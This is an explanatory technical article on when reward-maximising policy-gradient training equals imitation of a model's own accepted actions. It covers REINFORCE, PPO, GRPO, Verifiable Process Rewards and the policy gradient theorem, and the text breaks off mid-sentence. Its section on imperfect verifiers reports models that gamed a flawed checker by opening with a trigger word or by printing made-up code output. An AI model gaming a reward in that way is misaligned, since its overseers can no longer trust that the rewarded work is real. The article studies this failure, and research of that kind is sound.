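# When reward maximisation by policy gradient amounts to imitation learning

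## Behavioural cloning, expected reward and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning are two families of methods for training systems that choose actions, such as robots, game-playing programs and language models. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions itself and receives a number, the reward, for each one. Training then makes the well-rewarded actions more probable. In imitation learning, somebody supplies examples of good actions, and training makes the system more likely to act as in the examples. The feedback usually comes from a human expert, who either scores the system's behaviour or demonstrates the task (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

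The formulas for imitation learning and reinforcement learning can look almost the same. Developers most often train language models by reinforcement learning with policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of an action in proportion to the reward it earned. Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a set of lecture slides, describes the update as "Imitation gradient, but weighted by reward". If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, weighting by reward means discarding the wrong answers and imitating the right ones. Reinforcement learning of this sort is sometimes exactly imitation of the system's own successes. Whether it is depends on who chose the actions, how often each situation counts in the average, how the method scales the weights, and how many steps training takes on one batch of data.

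### Policies, rewards and verifiers

A *state* is the situation in which the system has to act, and an *action* is what it does there. A *policy* is a probability distribution over actions in a given state, written π(a|s). Training changes the policy's parameters θ, which in a neural network are the weights. The *reward* r(s, a) is a number that measures how good action a was in state s.

For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is the whole response. *Policy Gradient Methods* (Van Roy, 2025) instead takes the text in the model's context window as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The two descriptions are compatible because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

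A *verifier* is a program that scores an action, here with 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. It might compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. A state can have several valid actions. For example, a maths problem has many correct write-ups. The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that the verifier accepts an action sampled from the policy. Verifiers are most useful where good answers are hard to produce but easy to check, which Van Roy gives as the typical case for policy gradients in language models.

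### Two objectives

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Given N examples, each a state s_i with the action a_i that somebody took in it, cloning maximises the average log-probability of those actions:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i log π(a_i|s_i)

Cloning is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting. The probability of the whole data set is a product over examples, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. For language models the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes it with this objective, up to a sign.

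In each state, the policy that maximises L matches the action frequencies in the data. If a quarter of the examples show one action and three quarters another, it gives them probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. L also heavily penalises a policy for ruling out any action that appears in the examples, because log π falls without limit as π approaches zero.

The reward objective is the average reward of the policy's own actions:

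J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) r(s, a)

Here the state distribution d(s) is how often each state appears in the average. When the states are prompts from a fixed list, d(s) does not depend on θ. In tasks with many steps, it can depend on θ because earlier actions affect which states come up later. The policy gradient theorem extends what follows to that case.

With a 0/1 verifier and a single state, J is the pass rate. It doesn't depend on how the policy divides its probability among the valid actions, whereas L is optimised when that division matches the data. L also averages over fixed examples, while J averages over actions sampled from the policy, so changing θ changes the distribution over which J is averaged.

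### The log-derivative identity

That last point makes the gradient of J a little awkward. (The gradient, ∇, is the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest.) For cloning there is nothing to work out, since the gradient of L is the average of ∇ log π(a_i|s_i) over the examples. For the reward objective, only π depends on θ, so

∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a r(s, a) ∇π(a|s)

This is correct and not much use. A language model has far too many possible responses to sum over, and one cannot estimate the sum by sampling from the policy, because the factor π(a|s) that would make it an average over samples has gone. The chain rule of calculus brings it back. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, it follows that

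∇π(a|s) = π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s)

Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) r(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)

which is once more an average over the policy's own actions. To estimate it, draw a state, let the policy pick an action, look up the reward, and multiply ∇ log π by it. The reward enters only as a number. Nobody needs to differentiate it, so the verifier can be any program at all.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a class of algorithms on this identity. After each trial, every weight w in the network changes by

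Δw = α (r − b) ∂ log π(a|s)/∂w

where α is a step size and b is a number to subtract from the reward, the baseline. Williams named the class REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility", which reads the formula off from left to right. The main theorem is that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that with one step size for all weights it equals α times that gradient. A single update can still be far off, since the claim concerns the average. Williams also assumed that the distribution of inputs stays the same over time, and listed as the method's main disadvantages the lack of a general convergence theory and a susceptibility to false optima.

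### Why a baseline does no harm

Subtracting b looks as if it should change the result. On average it does not, provided b does not depend on the sampled action. The extra term in the gradient for a given state is b times

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities sum to one for every θ, so the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the policy's own actions, is zero. Subtracting a baseline from the reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The baseline may depend on the state and on past rewards.

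Subtracting a baseline does change the noise. Van Roy simulated a choice between two actions that pay a reward of 1 with probability 0.96 and 0.94. Nearly every trial ended in a reward, so without a baseline nearly every trial raised the score of whichever action the policy picked, and the probability of the better action wandered erratically. When Van Roy subtracted the running average of past rewards, the policy settled reliably on the better action. The resulting weight, the reward minus a baseline, is usually called the *advantage*, and some methods also rescale it.

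The proof requires the π that generates the actions to be the same π whose logarithm is differentiated. The sum above is generally not zero on a fixed set of examples, or on samples from an older policy after the current one has changed. Subtracting 0.5 from every weight in a cloning data set therefore adds a term to the gradient that pushes the policy away from all the examples at half strength. A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged in an on-policy method, which computes each update from fresh samples of the current policy, but may change it in other methods.

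### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is cloning on a model's own correct answers. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 100 solutions per question from a model already fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They dropped solutions with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, added these to the original data, and fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the result. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy rose from 35.9% with plain supervised fine-tuning to 41.7% with RFT. Removing duplicates left only about 5 of the roughly 53 correct solutions per question, so the data no longer reflect how often the model produced each solution. Other versions of RFT keep the duplicates,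 or repeat the whole cycle with the latest model.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) deals with a practical nuisance. Strictly, REINFORCE needs fresh samples after every step, and sampling is expensive. To reuse a batch from an older policy π_old, one can weight each sample by the ratio ρ = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s), which corrects for the fact that the current policy would have picked the action more or less often. Left alone, this objective invites very large changes to the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore replaced the term ρA for a sample with advantage A by

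min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the ends of the interval and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Take an action with probability 0.30 under the old policy. If its advantage is positive, the term stops growing once the probability passes 0.36; if its advantage is negative, there is nothing more to gain below 0.24. Should the probability move in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient that pulls it back survives. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 and the unclipped version −0.39. Clipping is still a soft restraint. It removes the incentive to move further and, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, does not limit the ratio itself.

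Schulman and colleagues also considered taking many steps on the sum of A log π with no ratio, which is weighted cloning on one batch. They called this poorly justified and reported that it often led to destructively large updates.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, changes how one computes the advantage. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate a baseline. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and standardises their rewards within the group:

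A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token of answer i gets this advantage, which goes into PPO's clipped objective together with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage and the clipped loss are separate design choices, so one can change either without changing the other. With 0/1 rewards and ten answers, five of them correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets +3 and each of the others gets −1/3. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives more weight to questions on which the rewards vary little, an effect that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes. If all ten answers are correct, or all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and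 the reward contributes nothing to the update.

The group mean is not strictly a baseline, because it includes the answer's own reward. Without the division, this would only multiply the average gradient by 1 − 1/G. The division also rescales the gradient differently for each prompt.

*DeepSeekMath* also writes the gradients of supervised fine-tuning, RFT, PPO and GRPO in a single formula, as an average of ∇ log π times a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 for supervised fine-tuning. For RFT it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For PPO, with one update per batch, it is the advantage, and GRPO adds a term from the penalty to the advantage. The only other difference is the source of the answers, which can be people, a frozen earlier model, or the current model. The shared formula makes the comparison easy to set up but does not settle it, because the coefficients and sources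 can change during training.

### One state, four actions

A small example makes the differences concrete. There is one state and there are four actions, and the verifier accepts A and B.

| Action | Probability | Verifier | Score (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | −2.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | −1.20 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | −0.92 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | −1.61 |

The pass rate is p = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The most probable action, C, is invalid. The policy picks B three times as often as A, so the example shows whether a method preserves that ratio.

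The policy is a softmax over four scores, or logits, so the probability of an action is the exponential of its score θ_a divided by the sum of the four exponentials. The scores in the table are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, but adding the same constant to all four would give the same policy. Training can change each score independently. In a large network, a change that helps with one answer usually disturbs others too. The example leaves out this complication, so any difference between two methods here comes from the methods themselves.

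For such a policy, the derivative of log π(a) with respect to the score of a is 1 − π(a), and with respect to the score of any other action k it is −π(k). The gradient of log π(B), in the order A, B, C, D, is therefore (−0.1, 0.7, −0.4, −0.2). A step along this gradient raises the score of B and lowers the other three scores, C's the most and A's as well, although A is valid.

### Five meanings of "equivalent"

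The claim that a policy gradient method "is just" imitation can mean at least five different things, and the known results linking policy gradients to imitation differ in which of these meanings holds.

The weakest mathematical claim is that two objectives have **the same gradient at one point**. A small step from that point is then the same under both, but the next step may differ. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for a 0/1 verifier in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, and state that it does not make their full algorithm equivalent to cloning.

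A much stronger condition is that the two methods have **the same objective**, meaning that the two functions agree for every θ, perhaps up to an added constant or a positive factor. Training on either function with the same optimiser then gives the same result, however long it runs. Small changes in the weights on the samples are enough to make the objectives differ. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that for 0/1 rewards the choice of weights determines which function of the pass rate p training maximises. Plain REINFORCE maximises p, a common form of rejection sampling maximises something close to log p, and GRPO maximises something close to the arcsine of the square root of p. These functions all increase with p on a single question, but over many questions they give different questions different emphasis. The slope of log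 p is 1/p, so a question with a pass rate of 0.1 counts five times as much, relative to one at 0.5, as it does under plain REINFORCE.

One objective can also **bound the other from below**. If the two are equal at the current policy, any gain in the bound from there guarantees at least as large a gain in the other objective, which justifies taking several steps on the bound. If both are smooth, their gradients are also equal at the current policy. But the policy that maximises the bound can be quite different from the one that maximises the other objective. PPO's clipped objective is a lower bound of this type on the unclipped one.

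The two objectives can also have **the same solutions**, meaning that the same policies maximise both, whatever route training takes. Davis and Recht observe that if the model is expressive enough, every increasing function of the pass rate is maximised when all the probability lies on correct answers. They compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions in classification. Their observation describes the end of a perfect optimisation. Even in the four-action example, the maximum is not unique, since every split of the probability between A and B gives a pass rate of 1, and a softmax with finite scores can approach that value but not reach it.

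Last, two methods may produce **equally good trained models**, which has to be tested by experiment. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by several methods and averaged its accuracy over three maths benchmarks. GRPO reached 56.3%, and a version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with PPO's ratio and clipping reached 56.1%. *DeepSeekMath* had found that GRPO did better than fine-tuning on freshly sampled correct answers, but its GRPO used a learned reward model and its fine-tuning used a plain correctness check, so the algorithm was not the only difference. Equal scores also do not imply equal policies. Xiong and colleagues found that training on correct answers alone quickly narrowed the range of answers the model gave, and that GRPO was slower at first but overtook it later.

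## Verifiable Process Rewards: when the two gradients are equal

Verifiable Process Rewards (VPR) is a training method in which a program checks every move a language model makes in a game or puzzle and rewards each acceptable one. Yuan and colleagues, who introduced VPR, prove that an idealised version of its update equals one step of cloning on the model's own acceptable moves. The proof is only a few lines long, so it is easy to see what the equality depends on.

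### A verifier for every move

Most reinforcement learning with verifiers rewards only the final result. In a Sudoku with 40 empty cells, a model that fills 39 correctly and one wrongly gets the same reward as a model that fills all 40 wrongly. VPR instead gives a reward V(s, a) of 1 or 0 at every turn, so each of the 39 correct moves receives a reward of 1.

A solver written for each game gives the verdicts. Each Sudoku puzzle has a unique solution, and the solver accepts a move if the digit matches it. The model may fill any empty cell, so a puzzle with 40 blanks starts with 40 valid moves. For Minesweeper, the solver uses all mine layouts consistent with the numbers on the board to compute the probability that each hidden cell holds a mine. It accepts revealing a cell with the lowest probability, or flagging a cell that certainly holds a mine. If no cell is certain to be safe, an accepted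 move can still hit a mine. For Tic-Tac-Toe, the solver estimates the value of each move with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates 10,000 continuations per move by default, and accepts the move with the highest estimate.

Each move's reward depends only on the verdict for that move. The training rule passes no credit back from later turns, so any foresight has to come from the solver. For instance, the Tic-Tac-Toe search looks ahead, and the Sudoku check takes the whole solution into account.

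The model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, writes out its reasoning before giving a move. The action a in π(a|s) is therefore the whole response, but the verifier checks only the move at the end. A vast number of responses can end in the same valid move, and all of them count as valid, even those with bad reasoning.

### Proposition 1, line by line

Take a fixed state distribution d(s), collected by the old policy π_old. The reward objective is the average verdict on the current policy's actions:

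J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) V(s, a)

Only π depends on θ, so the log-derivative identity gives the gradient as an average over the policy's own actions, as it did for a general reward:

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) V(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)

Now take the cloning objective. The old policy chooses the actions, the verifier discards the invalid ones, and training maximises the log-probability of the rest:

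L(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π_old(a|s) V(s, a) log π(a|s)

Here the sampling probabilities π_old are constants, and only the logarithm depends on θ:

∇L(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π_old(a|s) V(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)

The two gradients differ in one factor, which is π(a|s) in the first and π_old(a|s) in the second. These factors are equal at θ = θ_old, so the gradients are equal (Proposition 1). Yuan and colleagues call this result a first-order interpretation of VPR as "on-policy filtered imitation".

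The equality depends most on the assumption that d is fixed. If d depended on θ, the product rule would add a term containing ∇d(s) that the cloning gradient lacks. This term would credit a move for leading to states where valid moves are easier to find. In a real game the policy's moves do affect which states come up, so the proposition describes the gradients after the set of visited states is frozen. The verdict must not depend on θ either. A solver meets this condition, but a language model that grades itself with the weights it is training meets it only if the training code treats the grade as a constant.

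The same derivation works for any reward r(s, a), but the 0/1 reward makes L simple to interpret. With weights of 0 and 1, L is the log-likelihood of a filtered data set. With a reward such as 2.7, maximising L would be weighted cloning, and with a negative reward it would be hard to call imitation.

The proposition also assumes that the verifier accepts exactly the optimal actions, but the proof doesn't use this assumption. The equality holds even for a verifier that accepts only bad actions. The assumption is needed only to conclude that the policy imitates good actions. Without it, the policy imitates whichever of its own actions the verifier accepts.

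The remaining condition is θ = θ_old. The two objectives are different functions, and only their gradients agree at this point. The four-action example shows how quickly the objectives diverge as θ moves away from θ_old.

### The four actions again

The policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and the verifier accepts A and B, so the pass rate p is 0.4. For a softmax over free scores, the reward gradient for action a is π(a) times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A valid action therefore gets π(a)(1 − 0.4), and an invalid one gets −0.4 π(a):

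∇J = (0.06, 0.18, −0.16, −0.08)

For the cloning gradient, we take A with weight 0.1 and B with weight 0.3 from the old policy. Each sample raises its own score and lowers all four scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the gradient is (0.1, 0.3, 0, 0) − 0.4 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) = (0.06, 0.18, −0.16, −0.08), as before.

The two objectives have different values. J is 0.4, and L is 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.3 log 0.3, or about −0.59. After one step of size 1 along the shared gradient, the policy is about (0.107, 0.362, 0.344, 0.186). If training draws fresh samples, the next reward gradient is (0.057, 0.192, −0.162, −0.088). If it keeps cloning the old batch, the next gradient is (0.057, 0.155, −0.138, −0.075). The directions are still similar, but the cloning gradient is now smaller for B, because the old batch contains B at its old frequency. The difference grows with every further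 step on the same batch, and the section on reward-weighted regression describes the eventual result.

The average in L counts rejected samples as zeros. Code that discards them and averages over the remaining samples divides the gradient by p, which here multiplies it by 2.5. With a single state, this changes only the step size.

### Imitating oneself and imitating an expert

Suppose that an expert picks A and B equally often, and the model clones the expert. The gradient is the difference between the expert's probabilities and the model's:

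(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) − (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.2, −0.4, −0.2)

Both methods raise A and B and lower C and D, but they favour different valid actions. Expert cloning raises A twice as much as B, because A is further below the expert's frequency. The reward gradient raises B three times as much as A, because the model picks B, and is rewarded for it, three times as often. After one step of size 1, the ratio of B to A rises from 3 to about 3.4 under the reward gradient and falls to about 2.5 under expert cloning.

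So the policy imitates its own valid choices, and it shifts further towards the ones that were already most likely. The difference from expert cloning is largest for valid actions that the model almost never tries. If A had probability 0.001 and B 0.399, the reward gradient on A's score would be 0.0006, while expert cloning would give 0.499. A demonstration can teach a move that the model would almost never sample, whereas the reward can only reinforce moves it does sample. Yuan and colleagues' untrained model solved only 3.9% of Sudoku puzzles but filled 63% of cells correctly, so it had plenty of valid moves to learn from.

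Training the model to imitate its own accepted responses also has a practical advantage, because they include reasoning in the model's own style. A Sudoku solver can supply the right digit but not this reasoning, so cloning its moves would train the model to answer without reasoning first, unless someone wrote the missing reasoning.

A solver can also supply more than yes or no. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, used solvers for Minesweeper, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour to measure how far each state is from a win. Each move by the language model then earns the reduction in that distance: 1 for an optimal step, 0 for a wasted one and a negative number for a harmful one. They prove that adding this signal to GRPO maximises the task reward while minimising the cross-entropy

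−Σ_a π(a|s) log π_solver(a|s)

averaged over the states the model visits. They describe this as distilling the solver into the model. The proof assumes that the solver's action probabilities grow exponentially with the value of the action, that the solver's advantages are small, and that the visited states are frozen.

In a fixed state, this cross-entropy is linear in π, so minimising it is the same as maximising expected reward with log π_solver as the reward. The optimum puts all probability on the solver's most probable action, or on any mixture of actions tied for most probable. Cloning would instead reproduce the solver's probabilities, so "distilling" is a slightly loose term here. If the solver gave A and B equal probability, the graded signal would still push B harder than A, again because the model samples B more often.

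Wang and colleagues also give the standard argument against training on a solver's games, which is that the games include only states an expert reaches, so the model learns little about what to do after its first mistake. The next section discusses state coverage.

### Where the full algorithm leaves the proposition

The proposition describes an exact average over a fixed set of states, with one infinitesimal step. The training run does not meet these conditions exactly. Yuan and colleagues say that their propositions are idealised, and that normalisation and clipping add further effects.

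VPR standardises (or "whitens") its rewards as GRPO does, but its group consists of 128 games from different starting positions instead of several answers to one prompt, and it standardises the rewards separately at each turn. Subtracting the average is nearly harmless, since with 128 games each reward hardly affects its own baseline. However, it gives rejected moves negative weights, so a single update pushes away from bad moves as well as towards good ones, and the average update matches that of filtered cloning only because the samples come from the current policy. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales all the games at a given turn by the same factor, so it changes the balance between turns but not between positions within a turn. For example, the standard deviation is 0.3 at a turn where 90% of moves are valid and 0.5 at a turn where half are, so the division increases the weight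 of the first turn's gradient relative to the second's by a factor of about 1.7.

Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, because the ratio π/π_old is then 1. On later steps, it sets the gradient to zero for some samples.

The sampling settings are a less obvious departure. The model played at temperature 0.6, which sharpens its distribution, and sampled only from the 100 most probable tokens at each position. Unless the training code computes log π under the same sharpened distribution, it differentiates the log-probability of a different policy from the one that produced the samples. In the four-action example, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the frequency of A from 10% to about 5%. The update for A's score falls by more than three quarters, and the rare valid action falls even further behind the common one.

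### What the experiments compared

VPR did better than training on the final result alone in all three games. The model trained with VPR solved 56.3% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 48.4% for training on the final result, and 10.4% of Minesweeper boards, compared with 3.9%. Yuan and colleagues also tried a reward that estimates progress by having the model play out each position 100 times. This reward reached only 34.7% on Sudoku, well below training on the final result, so frequent feedback is not enough if it is noisy.

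Yuan and colleagues use a toy game to show why a reward at every turn should help. The game has T moves, each correct independently with probability p, and the player wins only if every move is correct. When each move is rewarded separately, the expected gradient is proportional to T p(1 − p). When only a win is rewarded, it is proportional to T pᵀ(1 − p). For 40 moves at p = 0.9, the second is about 60 times smaller, because only 1.5% of games are won and losses give almost no information about which move was wrong. Real puzzles are less simple, and whitening makes up some of the difference by enlarging rare rewards.

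The trained models also did somewhat better on tasks they had not practised. Their average score on seven general benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and science questions, rose from 60.9 to between 62.2 and 62.6, depending on the game used for training. Training on the final result gave at most 61.5. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, success rose from 24.2% to 28.6% for the model trained on Minesweeper. These gains are small, and the reported spread comes from repeating the evaluation, so it does not show how much results would vary between training runs.

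Every baseline is another way of rewarding the model, so the experiments compare rewards for moves with rewards for results. They do not test whether VPR is better than imitation. Yuan and colleagues did not train a model to imitate the solver's moves directly. Wang and colleagues, whose solver signal raised average success on their three games from 44.7% to 62.1%, argue that direct imitation would work less well, but they did not test it either. The obvious control for Proposition 1 is also missing. It would be filtered cloning on the model's own valid moves, with fresh samples at every step. Under the proposition, this should perform about the same as VPR, apart from noise and the departures above.

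### Proposition 2: when the verifier is wrong

Since the policy imitates whatever the verifier accepts, errors in the verifier go straight into the data. Let V* be the correct verifier, V̂ the one in use, and ε the fraction of the policy's actions on which they disagree. By the formula for ∇J, the difference between the two gradients is

ĝ − g* = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) (V̂(s, a) − V*(s, a)) ∇ log π(a|s)

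Where the verifiers agree, the bracket is zero. Where they disagree, it is 1 or −1. The length of an average is at most the average of the lengths, so if ∇ log π is never longer than some number G, then

‖ĝ − g*‖ ≤ G ε

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the bias grows at most linearly with the error rate, with no extra factor for the length of the game. They use this to argue for exact solvers over learned judges.

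The bound is correct, but it can make a bad verifier seem safer than it is, because it limits the size of the error but not its direction. The table shows the gradient in the four-action example under four verifiers.

| Verifier | ε | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Flips 20% of verdicts at random | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.108 | −0.096 | −0.048 |
| Always accepts D as well | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
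| Always accepts C as well | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.16 |

Random flips and the acceptance of D have the same ε. Random flips shrink the gradient to 60% of its size without changing its direction. Accepting D changes a push from −0.08 to +0.08, so the policy learns to do something wrong.

The first of these results is general. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate ρ₀ and rejects right ones at rate ρ₁, independently of everything else, the expected reward is (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) times the true reward plus the constant ρ₀. The constant acts as a baseline and drops out, leaving the true gradient at a smaller scale, provided the two rates add up to less than 1. Experiments mostly agree with this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies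 of verifier error, cites a Qwen model that reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. It also cites a Llama model that collapsed with 30% flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning, so training must also depend on more than the gradient's expected direction.

For consistent errors, the important question is whether the wrong action takes over. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The objective depends only on the total probability of acceptance, so it makes no distinction between the two. Write q for the share of wrong responses among the accepted ones, and s_H, s_G and s_N for the gradients of the log-probability of the wrongly accepted, the correct and the rejected group. Under exact gradient ascent, q grows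 if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term measures whether the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours the wrongly accepted ones. It can have either sign. The second term is never negative, and with the gradients s held constant it grows with q, so an increase in the error reinforces itself.

In the four-action example, the first term is −0.625 and the squared length is 1.625, whichever of C and D the verifier wrongly accepts. The wrong action's share therefore grows if q is above about 0.38. If the verifier accepts D, q is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, and D's share falls even though its score rises. If the verifier accepts C, q is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and C's share grows. In that case the measured reward rises throughout, but the true pass rate rises only from 0.40 to about 0.42, while D still has probability to lose, and then falls as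 C takes probability from A and B.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found both outcomes in real training. They taught small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers and planted errors in the verifier. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word, the result depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model learned to open with the word and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly, and its accuracy stalled. With "python", it learned to write code that was never run, followed by a made-up output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

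Egashira and colleagues trace the difference to how often the trigger appears at the start and whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than average. Rare triggers that went with bad answers disappeared, much as D's share does in the example. The initial error rate did not predict the result well. Training plateaued when the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and the result was worse with a strictly more accurate verifier that accepted errors on only one side.

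This is consistent with Proposition 2, because ε is an average over the *current* policy's actions. If the verifier errs on 1% of the current policy's responses, the bias is guaranteed to be small only for that policy. Training then moves the policy towards responses on which the verifier errs, so ε rises and the bound loosens. When the verifier accepted approximately correct answers, the rate at which it accepted wrong ones rose to nearly 100% by about step 50.

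An exact Sudoku solver makes no such errors. The Tic-Tac-Toe search does, and Yuan and colleagues measured their effect by reducing the number of simulations per move. They scored the trained model by its average result against a strong opponent, where 0 is the best possible. When moving first, it scored −0.09 with 10,000 simulations, −0.13 with 1,000 and −0.48 with 100. The last score is worse than the untrained model's −0.31, and the average on the general benchmarks also fell, from 60.9 to 58.5. Yuan and colleagues take this as agreeing with the linear bound. But random errors at any moderate rate should have produced slow progress, and this model got worse. A shallow search probably misjudges the same kinds of position repeatedly, which would make its errors more like accepting C than like random ones.

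Moya and colleagues prove that a training log containing only responses, verdicts and quantities computed from them looks exactly the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. Detecting the errors therefore requires outside information about correctness. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to repair most of the damage in the runs that had stalled, but the runs that had collapsed needed it on every second step.

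## DAgger and multi-step tasks: what changes when the policy changes the states

The reward gradient equals the cloning gradient when the state distribution is fixed. But in a game, a robot task or a conversation, early actions affect which states come up later, so the state distribution changes with the policy. If we treat the distribution as fixed, we lose the part of the reward gradient that credits actions for leading to better states.

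### A two-step example

In an example task with two moves, the policy picks L or R in the starting state, each with probability 0.5. After L, it gets the second move right with probability 0.9, and after R with probability 0.2. The task succeeds if the second move is right, so the success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. A local verifier, which checks one move at a time, accepts both L and R because both are legal.

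Cloning the valid first moves gives no preference between L and R. Each makes up half of the data and the policy already picks each half the time, so the cloning gradient is zero. But the policy would do better if it picked L more often. For a softmax over two scores, raising L's score moves probability from R to L at a rate of π(L)π(R) = 0.25. Success rises by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 per unit of probability moved, so the true gradient on L's score is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175.

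This is the ∇d term from the product rule, which disappears if we freeze the states. The policy reaches the state after L with probability π(L) and the state after R with probability π(R). Raising L's score changes these frequencies at rates of 0.25 and −0.25. Multiplying these rates by the success rates and adding the results gives 0.25 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.175.

How much the missing term matters depends on what determines the success rates. If they reflect the policy's current skill, training on single moves also improves the second move, and does so faster after R, where the policy has more to learn. Once the policy always succeeds from both states, L and R are equally good and the missing term no longer matters. But if the success rates depend on luck that training cannot change, the local method stays at 0.55, while a policy that always picks L gets 0.9. Minesweeper has some of this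 luck. Two cells may be equally likely to hold a mine, so the VPR solver accepts both, even though revealing one would make the rest of the board much easier to work out.

### The policy gradient theorem

Computing ∇d directly would require a model of how the environment responds to every action. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that this is unnecessary. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. Let d(s) now be the expected number of visits to s in an episode, with later visits discounted if later rewards are. Then

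∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s)

This is the same as the formula for a fixed state distribution, except that the long-run value Q replaces the immediate reward r. It contains no derivative of the state distribution d, even though d depends on θ.

The proof shows where that dependence went. The value of a state, V(s), is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions, so the product rule gives

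∇V(s) = Σ_a Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s) + Σ_a π(a|s) ∇Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The reward and the environment's transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so ∇Q(s, a) is the expected ∇V of the next state. The gradient at s is therefore a local term plus the average gradient one step later. Applying the same formula to each later state leaves one local term for every state visited, and the sum of these terms is the gradient given by the policy gradient theorem. Q already includes an action's effect on later states, so adding ∇d would count that effect twice.

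In the example, Q is 0.9 for L and 0.2 for R, and the local term at the starting state is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.175.

Q is usually unknown, but one can replace it with the total reward observed after the action, which gives REINFORCE for multi-step tasks. Sutton and colleagues also proved that the gradient remains exact when one uses a learned approximation of Q that satisfies certain conditions. As with a single step, one may subtract any baseline that depends only on the state.

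### Cloning moves and cloning whole trajectories

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Its probability is the probability of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each transition. Only the policy's factors depend on θ, so for a trajectory τ

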